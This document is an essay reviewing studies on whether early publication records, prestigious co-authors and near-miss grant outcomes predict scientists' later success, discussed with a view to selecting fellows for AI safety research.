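*Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) is closer to a fellowship's situation, because it uses only the first three years after a scientist's first paper to predict later success. The study covered 22,601 people in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who started between 1980 and 1998. It counted someone as a top scientist in a given year if they were among the most cited 5% in their discipline that year. Everyone in the sample published for at least 20 years, and about a quarter were top scientists in year 20, so this was again a group of survivors.

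They identified the researchers in the top tenth for papers, citations and institutional prestige during those three years. Among people in the top tenth on all three, more than 75% became top scientists. Among people in the top tenth on none, 15.7% became top scientists if they had not written with one, and 27.2% if they had. Writing with a top scientist made no detectable difference for people in the top tenth on all three. Logistic regressions on the early record, including co-authorship, had AUCs between 0.71 in chemistry and 0.79 in cell biology, which means they ranked a future top scientist above another researcher about three times in four.

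To see whether the co-author mattered, Li and colleagues matched nearly 4,900 pairs of junior researchers who had ten or fewer early citations. The two researchers in each pair had similar institutions and similar numbers of papers and citations, but only one had written with a top scientist. Over 20 years, the researchers with a top co-author collected 18% more citations in neuroscience and 37% more in physics, with the other two disciplines in between. They also received more citations per paper and later wrote with more top scientists.

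Matching accounts for differences that appear in the record. A famous scientist choosing between two students with two papers each can also see which one asks better questions, but no database records that. Li and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that famous scientists chose more promising students, though they think the collaboration itself is the more plausible cause of later success. The cause hardly matters for selecting candidates, provided that mentors elsewhere pick students in the same way. But it matters a great deal to a fellowship that wants to claim credit for its fellows' later success, since the fellowship also chose them.

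### Top journals as gates

Early papers in prestigious journals seem to predict success as well. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) describes a study of 1,933 business scholars by Hou and colleagues (2022), in which early papers in top journals strongly predicted long-term career success. Scholars with such papers were also more likely to attract leading collaborators or get positions at prestigious institutions, so the papers may predict success partly because they bring these advantages. In economics, a few journals count so heavily toward tenure that the people who decide on it help make the prediction come true.

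Kwiek and Roszka argue that top journals work as selection gates throughout science. They analysed 433,546 articles by 144,314 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021, in five six-year periods. In every period and discipline, papers in the top 10% of journals were heavily concentrated among the most productive tenth of scientists. In lower-ranked journals, the most productive scientists and the others hardly differed.

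Kwiek and Roszka's study is weaker evidence about forecasting than it appears. They measured productivity with a formula that gives extra weight to papers in prestigious journals, so some of the concentration is built in: publishing in those journals is one way to enter their top tenth. They also compared groups within each period, which cannot show that publishing in top journals early leads to a better career. The study does show how few people get into those journals. If the argument holds in machine learning, leading conferences play the role of top journals. An accepted paper at one of them would then predict a good job partly because employers look for it, and would predict it less well if they stopped.

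### The best performers were often not early stars

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict these findings in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, concluding that early stars and later stars are mostly different people. They reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult performers at international level, including athletes, chess players, composers and scientists. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of the adult internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. People who competed internationally at both ages made up little more than a tenth of those who did so at either. The overlap with early stars in the same domain was similar for chess players who reached the world's top ten as adults and for students at leading British universities.

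They also found that the very best performers had often been behind the nearly best earlier in their careers. One dataset compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. Early in the 28 years before the award or nomination, the laureates ranked lower on citations within their disciplines than the other nominees. In another dataset, 45 German laureates were less likely than 307 winners of the country's highest national science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to get their first full professorship. At age 14, chess players who later reached the world's top three were rated 62 points below those who later reached fourth to tenth place, but they were 48 points ahead at their peak. The chess comparison includes only 24 players.

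Güllich and colleagues cite studies of more than a million young and sub-elite people in which early performance predicts later performance. They claim that this relationship reverses among the highest performers.

Critics think that selection produces the reversal. In a reply quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), the researcher Michel Nivard calls the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, argues that researchers who sample the elite have already filtered on the success they want to explain.

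A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientists are strong starters. Ten of them make a prize-winning discovery, as do 18 of the other 900, so a strong start makes the prize five times as likely. Everyone who makes such a discovery is nominated and wins. Another 45 strong starters are nominated because of their reputation, without making such a discovery, and so are 18 of the ordinary starters. Strong starters therefore make up 36% of the 28 laureates but 71% of the 63 losing nominees. Anyone who compared only these two groups would wrongly conclude that a strong start lowers the chance of winning.

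This objection holds only if early performance helps people get into the sample. Selecting on adult success alone would weaken the relationship between early and adult performance, but would not reverse it if both measures followed a bell curve. The objection is therefore strong for Nobel nominees, whose nominators know their whole careers, and for athletes, whose early results help to decide who gets coaching and stays in the sport. It is weaker for the chess players, who enter the comparison on their adult rating alone. These comparisons can't show how much of the reversal would remain in a sample of everyone who started.

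### How strong persistence and late stars fit together

Early and later stars can be mostly different people even without a reversal. Kwiek and Szymula concluded that scientists are locked into their ranks. But applying Güllich and colleagues' overlap measure to that study's early and mid-career top tenths gives an overlap of 35%, meaning that 65% of the people in the two groups differ.

The overlap shrinks further when success is defined more narrowly, as membership in a smaller top group at both stages. The next table shows this, assuming bell curves and a correlation of 0.76, which fits Kwiek and Szymula's data.

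| Top group at both stages | Later top group who were in it early | Share expected by chance | "Different people", by the overlap measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 52% | 10% | 65% |
| Top 1% | 33% | 1% | 80% |
| Top 0.1% | 21% | 0.1% | 88% |

If stars are the top one person in a thousand, and early and later output are correlated as strongly as anything in the literature on scientific output, almost 90% of the people who are stars at either stage would be stars at only one. Güllich and colleagues report about the same figure for athletes and chess players. An early star would still be about 200 times as likely as a random peer to be a star later, but most later stars would come from the people who weren't early stars, because there are so many more of them.

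Differences in group size also limit some of the published overlaps. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the two would be 80% different even if every gifted child became a top earner.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Years of steady papers in good journals will put someone in Kwiek and Szymula's top tenth, while a Nobel Prize usually rewards one discovery. As the Q model predicts, a scientist's general level is easier to forecast than the date or impact of their best work. Fellowships that want reliable researchers can therefore rely more on an early record than those looking for the one person who changes the field.

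Güllich and colleagues' remaining evidence is that laureates had studied or worked in more disciplines than winners of national awards. One of their explanations is that people who try several fields are more likely to find the one that suits them. This comparison has the same selection problem as the others, so it is only suggestive. But many people come to AI safety from physics, neuroscience or software engineering, and have few papers in the field because they spent those years elsewhere. Kwiek and Szymula would count a physicist who switches after eight years of publishing as well into early career. A fellowship that looked only at AI safety papers would treat the same person as a beginner and ignore most of the record that has any predictive value.

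## Tests of forecasts made from early records

High persistence in old records suggests that forecasting might work, but testing this requires making forecasts. Researchers fit a model to some careers, use it to predict a different set, and measure the error. Testing the model on the careers it was fitted to would make it look more accurate than it is, because it also fits coincidences in those careers. For example, if three of the twenty most successful biologists in a small sample happened to publish in the same obscure journal, a regression would link that journal to success, but the link would not hold in the next sample.

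A forecast must also use only what a selector could have known at the time. Krauss and colleagues used a regression to test which early advantages were associated with ranking in the most cited third of their sample of prominent researchers during the first five years. The researchers gained those advantages during the same five years, so the regression could not have predicted who would start well.

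### The h-index formula

Much of the debate about career forecasts goes back to a formula that Acuna, Allesina and Kording published in *Nature* in 2012. It predicts a scientist's h-index some years ahead from five numbers that anyone can read off a publication list:

- h, the current h-index
- n, the number of papers
- t, the years since the first paper
- j, the number of different journals the scientist has published in
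- q, the number of papers in a few prestigious journals (for neuroscientists, *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *PNAS* and *Neuron*)

The formula is a weighted sum:

future h = a + b₁h + b₂√n + b₃t + b₄j + b₅q

The weights come from a regression, with a separate set for each horizon. Because the formula uses the square root of the paper count, going from one paper to four adds as much as going from four to nine.

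Acuna, Allesina and Kording fitted a formula for predicting the h-index to data on 3,085 neuroscientists. According to wkiri's blog post *Predicting h-index*, its R² was 0.92 for forecasts one year ahead, 0.67 for five years and 0.48 for ten. *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012), from the Feinberg School of Medicine at Northwestern University, where Kording had his laboratory, described the formula as more than twice as accurate as the h-index for predicting future success in the life sciences.

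The blogger tested the calculator on data from two years earlier, when their h-index was 12. It predicted 19 and the actual figure was 17, an error of 12%. But 12 of those 17 points were already there when the forecast began. The calculator predicted a rise of 7 and the actual rise was 5, so it overestimated the growth by 40%.

### Why a forecast of the total looks good

A researcher's h-index can never fall, so their current h-index is included in any later one. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* that this alone makes forecasts of later h-index look accurate.

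In an invented example, five established researchers and five beginners each gain h-index points over five years. The gains in both groups are 6, 3, 5, 7 and 4 points, and they are uncorrelated with each person's starting h-index.

| Researcher | Rise over five years | Established: now → later | Beginner: now → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 → 10 | 0 → 6 |
| B | 3 | 8 → 11 | 1 → 4 |
| C | 5 | 12 → 17 | 2 → 7 |
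| D | 7 | 16 → 23 | 3 → 10 |
| E | 4 | 20 → 24 | 4 → 8 |

The current h-index accounts for 94% of the variation in the later h-index among established researchers and 50% among beginners. It accounts for none of the variation in how much the h-index rises in either group, so it does not help predict who will do more from now on.

Penner and colleagues calculated that if a scientist's index grows each year by a random amount, independent of the past, the correlation between the index at career age t and the index Δt years later is √(t / (t + Δt)). Squaring this gives an R² of t / (t + Δt). For a ten-year forecast, R² is 0.23 for someone in year 3 and 0.67 for someone in year 20.

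For scientists ten years into their careers, the same expression gives R² values of 0.91, 0.67 and 0.50 at one, five and ten years ahead, almost exactly what the formula achieved on the neuroscientists. The match is probably partly luck, since the neuroscientists were at different career stages and real scientists differ in how fast their indexes grow. Still, an R² of this size is not, on its own, evidence of predictive skill.

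Penner and colleagues also tested the point on artificial careers. They simulated physicists whose h-index rose each year by an amount drawn at random from all the yearly rises in their data. No simulated physicist was more promising than another, yet a regression on the current h-index gave a higher R² than the full formula had on real careers. In another test they kept the number of papers each physicist published each year but assigned the papers at random. R² was high again. This result counts less against the forecasts, because productive people tend to stay productive and the shuffling preserved those differences in productivity.

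Another flaw is that the formula pools people of all career ages. Some of its accuracy in a pooled sample comes from telling twenty-year veterans from newcomers, which fellowships can already do. The same team made this point in *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013), using 100 assistant professors of physics, two from each of the top 50 American departments. With all career ages pooled, the formula predicted reasonably well up to about six years ahead. R² dropped markedly when they used only records from one, two or three years after the first paper.

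The longer study covered 762 scientists: 476 physicists, 236 biologists and 50 mathematicians. With career ages pooled, R² was about 0.75 for prominent physicists and prominent biologists, even 15 years ahead. Forecasts from a single early year did worse, but over a ten-year horizon R² still reached 0.63 from year 3 and 0.73 from year 5. R² fell sharply when Penner and colleagues forecast the rise in the h-index instead of its total. It was lower again for the younger groups, which were assistant professors of physics, young biologists and graphene researchers. The current h-index also had much less weight in the regression, while the number of papers, the number of journals and papers in top journals mattered more.

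Among the prominent scientists, accuracy no longer increased steadily with career age when the target was the rise, except in the first two years. Forecasts from records one year after the first paper were especially poor. Most fellowship applicants are in those two years or have not reached them.

Penner and colleagues treat the figures for prominent scientists as an upper bound on what anyone could predict, which is doubtful because their samples suffer from range restriction. Even the assistant professors had beaten many rivals to get posts at the top 50 departments. Forecasts for everyone who starts a research career might be somewhat better, although the randomness of the first few papers would remain.

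### Papers not yet written

The rise in an h-index is still a mixed target because it comes partly from new papers and partly from new citations to old ones. A fellow who posted a well-timed paper shortly before a fellowship will collect citations throughout it, whether or not they do useful work there. Penner and colleagues make the same point about hiring. If two candidates will end up with the same h-index, they argue, an employer should prefer the one whose index will rise because of work done in the job.

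Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, found that future citations to a scientist's existing papers were predictable, but citations to their future papers were "hardly predictable". The best indicator of future citations to existing papers was the number of citations the scientist was currently receiving per year.

Penner and colleagues then compared three periods of the same careers: years 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. For each period, they counted only the papers published in it and the citations those papers received before that period ended. Among prominent physicists, paper counts, citations and h-index each showed low but statistically significant correlations from one period to the next. These correlations were slightly higher between the second and third periods than between the first and second. They were much smaller among the younger scientists.

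In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of forecasting in many fields, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) reproduce these results and call the performance of early-career scholars "effectively unpredictable". The review has no new career data, and its wording is stronger than that of Penner and colleagues, who disagreed with Mazloumian on this point because they found some correlation. A weak signal fits the evidence better than none. A weak signal is also consistent with the much stronger persistence that Kwiek and Szymula found, since they compared output over ten-year windows that began in year 5.

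The objection about totals also applies to the Q model. Sinatra and colleagues used a scientist's first 20 papers to forecast the h-index at 40 papers, so half of the papers counted already existed.

### New PhDs in biology

Laurance and colleagues (*BioScience*, 2013) asked which facts known when biologists finish their doctorates predict how many papers they will publish in the next ten years, which is closer to the problem a fellowship faces. From 1,447 academics at 35 universities on four continents, they found 182 who had finished their doctorates before 2000 and whose CVs they could obtain. As predictors, they tested the number of papers by the end of the doctorate, the date of the first paper, gender, whether English was the person's first language, and the prestige of the university that awarded the degree.

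The number of papers was the best predictor. Native English speakers, men and people who had published earlier had modest advantages. University prestige had almost no effect. Graduates of the top 100 universities averaged 26.1 papers by the end of the ten years, counting those from before the degree, and other graduates averaged 23.4.

To test the model's accuracy, they repeatedly left out a random tenth of the biologists, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the later output of those left out. R² was 0.14, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, and the mean prediction error was 88%. If predicted and actual output both followed a bell curve, the top tenth by predicted output would average about 0.65 standard deviations above the mean in actual output.

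Forecasts made later were more accurate. Paper counts at the end of the doctorate explained 8.4% of the deviance (a relative of R²) in papers over the next ten years. Paper counts three years after the doctorate explained 29% of the deviance in papers from years 4 to 10. The years being forecast do not overlap with the years used to make the forecast, so the improvement is not the arithmetic artifact that inflates the apparent accuracy of h-index forecasts.

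Laurance and colleagues conclude that counting early papers is an effective way to spot rising stars, and that supervisors should help students to publish early. Their advice to supervisors assumes that publishing early causes later success, which the study does not test. They also acknowledge that everyone in the sample had gone on to a long-term academic post, so the study cannot show what predicts leaving academia.

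Another small test followed junior biomedical faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* compared their h-indexes when the university proposed them for a federal grant programme for early-career staff. Those who later succeeded had averaged 12.0, and the others 10.7. The difference was not significant, but the standard errors were so large that the true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to +5 points. An index that divides credit by author position did no better, and people with very high scores on it had some of the lowest chances of success.

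Early papers do predict academic hiring well. *Success for scientists in the academic job market is highly predictable* (2014) reports a study in *Current Biology* which found that a scientist's chances of a faculty position are very predictable from the publication record alone. As with papers in top journals, this is partly a forecast of what hiring committees will do, and those committees consider publications when they hire. A fellowship that counted later jobs as proof of its good selection would have the same problem of circularity.

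### What became of selected economists

Economics offers a test of selection by credential, because leading doctoral departments, much like fellowships, choose a few students from a large pool. In *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, Conley and Önder (2014) tracked what North American graduates of 1986 to 2000 published in their first six years. They weighted each paper by its journal, counting an article in the *American Economic Review* (AER) as one unit. *The productivity of PhDs* (2014), an *Economist* article about the study, gives the sample as 14,300 people from 154 institutions.

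The median graduate of the top ten departments had fewer than 0.03 AER-equivalent papers after six years, while graduates at the 99th percentile of Harvard or MIT had more than 4. In a passage quoted by Niepelt in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, Conley and Önder estimate that only the top 10 to 20% of a typical class are likely to build a record that might earn tenure at a medium-level research university. A department's rank was a poor guide to its graduates' output. At the 85th percentile, graduates of Carnegie Mellon outperformed those of Chicago, Stanford and Berkeley.

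The percentiles in Conley and Önder's study rank graduates by what they published in the six years after graduation. Conley and Önder suggest that hiring committees might use the results to balance class rank against place of graduation, but a committee interviewing a new graduate does not yet know that rank and has to predict it.

The weights also make graduates' publication records look worse than they should. Sundstrom (2014), an economic historian, points out in the response *Surprisingly high non-success?* that an article in the leading economic history journal counts for about 5% of an AER article, and that co-authors split the credit. An economic historian who published ten such articles, four alone, three with one co-author and three with two, would get credit for (4 + 1.5 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.325, or about a third of one AER article. Sundstrom adds that some very able graduates choose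 jobs where employers judge them on internal reports and advice, as many people in AI safety do.

Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, studied about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities, including those of economics-related programmes in business and policy schools. They used a more generous measure, counting any paper in 137 well-cited journals. Even so, fewer than 60% of graduates ever published one, and about 45% published two. Most of those who published did so within six years.

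In economics, not publishing early in a career therefore predicts not publishing later quite well, partly because of the tenure system. Universities decide on tenure near the end of this early period, largely on the early record, and many of the economists they reject have less reason or time to publish afterwards.

These universities became more selective over the period. MIT's economics department admitted 38 of 794 applicants in 2014 and 27 of 895 in 2024. Yet Angrist and Diederichs found that output per graduate had changed little since the class of 1989. Admissions committees may already have been using most of the information in an application, so that being choosier added nothing. Limited space in leading journals could also explain the result. By 2020 graduates of these eight universities were writing about half of the papers in the top six journals, so they could not all have published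 more there even if each class had been better than the last.

The study also found that students of prolific advisers published more. But when Angrist and Diederichs compared whole schools as they employed more or fewer such advisers, they found much weaker evidence that the advisers caused the difference. This suggests that successful advisers attract students who would have done well anyway, so programmes built around mentors may overestimate how much the mentors help.

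### Whether better methods help

*Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (2016) used a linear regression with more features than the h-index formula, but its forecasts also became less accurate over longer horizons. Errors were larger for people with higher future h-indexes, whom a selector most wants to find in a heavy-tailed field.

*Predictive analysis of multiple future scientific impacts by embedding a heterogeneous network* used machine learning to predict which authors would be in the top 0.1% by h-index. The model had an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.852 for a crude baseline that assumed whoever was in the top group in 2013 would be there later. The baseline's AUC is low mainly because a yes-or-no prediction cannot rank the people inside each group. At the model's best setting, 75.7% of the people it named did reach the top group, and it found 73.9% of those who did. The baseline had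 the same percentages. For picking the top people, the model was no better than looking up who was already in the group, and that lookup cannot identify promising applicants with two papers, because none of them are in the group yet.

The Q model's limits on what the citations of one or three papers can reveal apply to any forecasting method, because no algorithm can recover information that the record does not contain. Better forecasts for beginners would require other information, such as the content of the papers, the code, or how the person responded when an experiment failed.

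Even detailed data may not be enough for accurate forecasts. Xu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams received data on children in more than 4,000 American families from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. On families the teams had not seen, the best R² was about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. For the other four outcomes it was at most 0.06, and complex models were barely better than very simple ones. Research careers are a different subject, but they also involve a long delay and many unrecorded events.

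Selectors need to know whether a forecast improves their decisions, as well as how accurate it is. In *Models for Predicting Research Impact*, written in the mid-2010s, Bertsimas and colleagues noted that no study had yet addressed whether early-career forecasts could improve tenure committees' decisions. They also pointed out that an earlier forecast for urologists, based on papers from their residency, looked only two to four years ahead, which is too short to represent long-term success. A forecast with an R² of 0.14 could help a committee whose own judgement is less accurate, but it would add little if the committee already counts the same papers.

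## What happens to people just above and below a funding cutoff

Early success can predict later success without causing it. To test whether it helps, researchers need to compare equally promising people, only some of whom succeeded early. They can do this with regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it.

### Why the line works almost like a lottery

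Reviewers' scores are noisy, so luck largely decides which side of the cutoff a borderline applicant lands on. The two groups should therefore have the same ability, ambition and past record on average. A real lottery would guarantee this, but researchers using regression discontinuity have to assume that everything that matters for a career, apart from the award, changes smoothly with the score across the cutoff.

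Comparing people just above and below a cutoff assumes that the two groups are otherwise similar. This assumption fails if somebody can move particular applicants across the line. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and a programme officer raised favoured applicants from 69 to 71. Their later success would not show that the funding helped. Researchers check for this by counting applicants at each score, since tampering tends to leave unusually many just above the cutoff and unusually few just below. They also compare the two groups' records from before the decision.

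Funders sometimes make exceptions to the cutoff, and the method can allow for them. Suppose a funder pays for 80% of the applicants just above the line and 20% of those just below, and the first group goes on to write three more papers per person than the second. Crossing the line changed whether 60% of people were funded, so the average effect of an award on those people is 3 / 0.6 = 5 papers. Economists call this a fuzzy design. It assumes that crossing the line affects careers only through the funding.

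Comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff estimates a grant's effect only for people near the cutoff, not for those who scored far from it. The comparison is also fair only if it includes every applicant near the cutoff, even those who later left research. Winning or losing a grant affects who stays, so if a study includes only people who are still active, the two groups may differ because of who left. Much of the debate over early setbacks is about this problem.

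### Near misses at the NIH

The best-known study of such setbacks is *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019). It examines applications made between 1990 and 2005 for the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 was worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The funding cutoff varied between review panels and years, so the researchers estimated it as the third-worst score among the funded proposals in each panel and year, where the chance of funding dropped sharply.

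The sample included only junior applicants (those who had first applied for an R01 within the previous three years) who scored within five points of the funding cutoff on a scale from 100 to 500. It had 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics from before the decision, including gender, earlier papers and earlier citations. These applicants already had years of training and a research record, so they were well ahead of a typical fellowship applicant.

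A near miss ended some people's careers as NIH researchers. In the following year, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer people still active, which Wang and colleagues defined as later applying for or receiving an NIH grant. Using a regression discontinuity, they estimate that one near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Among 623 people, that is nearly 80 who would otherwise have stayed.

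The near misses who stayed wrote about as many papers as the narrow winners, but a larger share of their papers were hits, meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners'. The gap was similar in years 6 to 10. Clinical trials also cited a larger share of the near misses' papers, 34% compared with 28.4%.

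The strength of this evidence depends on whether one counts papers or people. The gap in hit rates looks highly significant across thousands of papers (p < 0.001), but that test treats every paper as a separate observation, and papers by the same person tend to resemble each other. Near misses wrote 19% more hit papers per person than winners over ten years, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The regression discontinuity estimates, which allow for several papers by the same author, are only just significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that near misses did no worse than winners is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did better.

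Near misses also lost much less funding than the $1.3 million grant was worth. In the first five years, they received about $0.3 million less per person from the NIH than narrow winners, so many of those who stayed must have found other NIH money fairly quickly or won the grant despite their score. The gap disappeared in the second five years. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of a delay of a year or two than about the effects of losing funding altogether.

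### Whether the weaker applicants simply left

If a rejection drives out weaker researchers, those who remain will look better even though nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues call this the screening hypothesis and tested it in two ways. They first looked at records from before the funding decision. Among both near misses and narrow winners, people who left had been weaker than people who stayed, but the near misses who stayed had looked no better than the narrow winners who stayed.

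More narrow winners than near misses had stayed, so they then removed narrow winners until the same share of each group was left. They removed the people who had gone on to write the most papers with the fewest hits, which favors the narrow winners as much as possible. This raised the narrow winners' hit rate, but near misses still led on hit rate and on citations per paper. In the regression discontinuity version, however, the near misses' lead in hit papers per person was no longer statistically significant.

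This would settle whether screening explains the gap if everyone who stays after losing would also have stayed after winning. The surplus narrow winners would then be extra people, and removing the worst performers would remove the most that screening could explain. But losing may change which people stay as well as how many. Suppose 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners have the same spread of talent, scored from 1 to 100, and the award changes nobody's work. Twenty narrow winners stay, spread evenly across the range, with an average score of about 50. Only the ten best near misses stay, and they average 95.5. Removing the ten weakest of the twenty narrow winners raises the average of the rest to about 75, so the near misses still look far better even though rejection improved none of them.

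This example follows a simulation by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. They suspect that something similar produced the original finding. They analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, and found the same pattern near the cutoff as at the NIH. Between their first application and a later one, near misses published papers with 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for narrow winners. But that comparison includes only people who applied again. When Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the cutoff, the later papers of the two groups had about the same impact.

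The pattern is also inconsistent across funders. One *eLife* reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* read its supplementary results as showing an effect at only one of the six funders, Austria's FWF. The Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR) reported no sign of it in 1,263 of its own applications. Traag and colleagues state that over ten years they saw no setback effect at any funder, though another reviewer asked them to show that analysis.

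The replication also has weaknesses. Most of its programmes had no hard cutoff, so the researchers estimated a line and took the five funded and five unfunded applicants nearest to it. They had average citations but no list of each person's papers, so they could not count hits. Wang and colleagues' result also held when they counted as active anyone who had published at least one paper in the period. That definition excludes far fewer people than one based on grant applications, so screening can have less effect. In my example, 80% to 90% of each group drops out, whereas the NIH groups' losses differed by about 12 percentage points. Selection probably explains part of the NIH result, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

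If some real improvement remains, its source is unknown. Wang and colleagues checked whether near misses had turned to more novel research, found more eminent co-authors, changed topic or moved to another institution. None of these explained the gap, and 40% of near misses moved institution compared with 42% of narrow winners. There was weak evidence that near misses were slightly more likely to publish on fashionable topics, but controlling for this did not shrink the gap, and neither did controlling for all the factors together.

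To test whether the narrow winners had simply got worse, Wang and colleagues also compared the near misses with clear winners, who had scored 10 to 20 points better than the cutoff. In the three years before the decision, the clear winners had averaged 2.3 hit papers each, against 1.7 for the near misses. Ten years later, after the same trimming, the two groups performed about equally. This is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers consider an applicant's track record. Some of the clear winners had scored well after a lucky few years, so regression to the mean would have shrunk their lead anyway. The remaining explanation is effort or determination after a rejection, which Wang and colleagues suggest but publication records don't measure.

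### Where the money goes

Dutch data seem to show the opposite, that early winners get further ahead. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant for researchers who recently finished a doctorate. The Dutch research council, NWO, ranks applicants by score and funds them strictly from the top. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, then followed both groups into the competition for the council's mid-career grant, worth up to €800,000.

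| Outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won it | 10% | 26% |
| Won it, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, narrow winners of the Veni grant had received more than twice as much money from major Dutch and European grants as the near misses, a difference of about €180,000. Both figures exclude the Veni itself.

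Part of the gap opened because near misses were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Bol and colleagues found that this was by choice, since near misses had not left academia or moved abroad in greater numbers than narrow winners. Near misses who did apply also succeeded less often. If narrow winners had succeeded only at that rate, while still applying as often as they did, about 15% of them would have won the grant instead of 26%.

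Narrow winners who applied to the second competition must therefore also have done better with reviewers. Their publications don't explain this, since paper counts, citations and h-index showed no jump at the cutoff. Reviewers may have given them credit for the earlier grant, or the grant may have given them time to write a stronger proposal. Either way, the third row of the table fits poorly with the view that rejection toughens people or leaves only the best applicants. If rejection did either, near misses who applied again should have had some advantage in the second competition.

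The two studies can still both be right, because they measured different things in different people. Bol and colleagues measured money and posts, and counted everyone who had applied, including those who got nothing because they never applied again. Wang and colleagues measured citations per paper, mostly among people who stayed. A group can lose members and collect less money in total while the papers of those who remain are cited as often as anyone's. Both studies found that losing discouraged people from applying again, and neither found that winning led to more papers.

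The funding gap between applicants just above and just below the cutoff closed within ten years at the NIH, but in the Netherlands it was still widening after eight. This may be partly because young Dutch researchers depend heavily on a single series of grants, in which reviewers can see who won the previous one.

The Dutch effect was unusually large. In Traag and colleagues' data, 26% of funded early-career applicants later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of unfunded ones. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. So about nine points of the eleven-point gap reflected differences that existed before the decision, and the award itself had a small effect that was not quite statistically significant. They estimated from a model of all the applications that an average applicant had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after a win and 29%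 after a loss. They found no consistent sign that reviewers scored earlier winners higher, which contradicts half of what Bol and colleagues concluded.

### Fellowships and postdoctoral awards

R01 and Veni applicants already have doctorates, but many fellowship applicants do not, so the closest large comparison is with graduate students. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 science and engineering students who had either won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation between 1995 and 2005 or received an honourable mention, which carries no funding. The fellowship pays for three years of study. It raised the chance of finishing the doctorate by 2.5 percentage points and of going on to an academic research post by 4.3 points, but had no significant effect on getting a tenure-track job.

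Fellows also published more, were cited more and were more likely to write papers with their supervisors, although the gains were smaller for the strongest students. Graddy-Reed and colleagues had no strict score cutoff and instead compared matched students with similar backgrounds, so some of the gains may reflect qualities that the selectors saw but that were missing from the data.

The Rubicon grant, another Dutch award from NWO, allows a cleaner test. It funds up to two years of research, usually abroad, for people who have just finished their doctorates. *Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) used data on 2,292 applicants from 2005 to 2013, of whom 697 won. Committees ranked the applicants, and NWO funded them in order until the money ran out. Nobody could apply twice, so applicants who narrowly missed could not win the same grant later and complicate the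 comparison. The grant had no significant effect on whether people left academia or on their number of papers, citations or co-authors. Non and colleagues suggest that rejected applicants found other ways to start an academic career. They also cite a Swiss study in which a similar scholarship did widen researchers' networks, but its applicants were further along in their careers and could stay abroad for up to three years.

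Two teams have studied the NIH's postdoctoral fellowship, the F32, and disagree about the method. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied regression discontinuity to applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a fellowship led to about one additional paper over five years, a gain of 20%. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, they found that the much larger R01 also led to about one extra paper, a gain of only 7%. They suggest that rejected applicants often find funding elsewhere.

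Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, object that the F32 has no real cutoff. NIH staff consider their institute's priorities as well as the scores, and 12.3% of applicants received a decision out of line with their score. A fuzzy regression discontinuity design can handle some exceptions, but the earlier study may have put the cutoff in the wrong place because it grouped applications only by institute and year, while staff decide within each institute and funding round.

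Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with losers who had similar scores and backgrounds. Among the applicants they analysed, 20.4% of fellows later won an R01 or an equivalent grant, compared with 12.2% of the others. After matching, the fellowship accounted for 2.6 to 4.6 of those 8.2 percentage points. A programme that took credit for the whole gap would overstate its effect two- or threefold. AI safety fellowships could run similar comparisons on their own admissions lists.

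A two-year F32 cost about $120,000 in 2018, so each additional R01 winner cost roughly $2.6 million to $4.6 million in fellowships, based on the matched estimate. That ignores the research the fellows did in the meantime, which may be most of the value.

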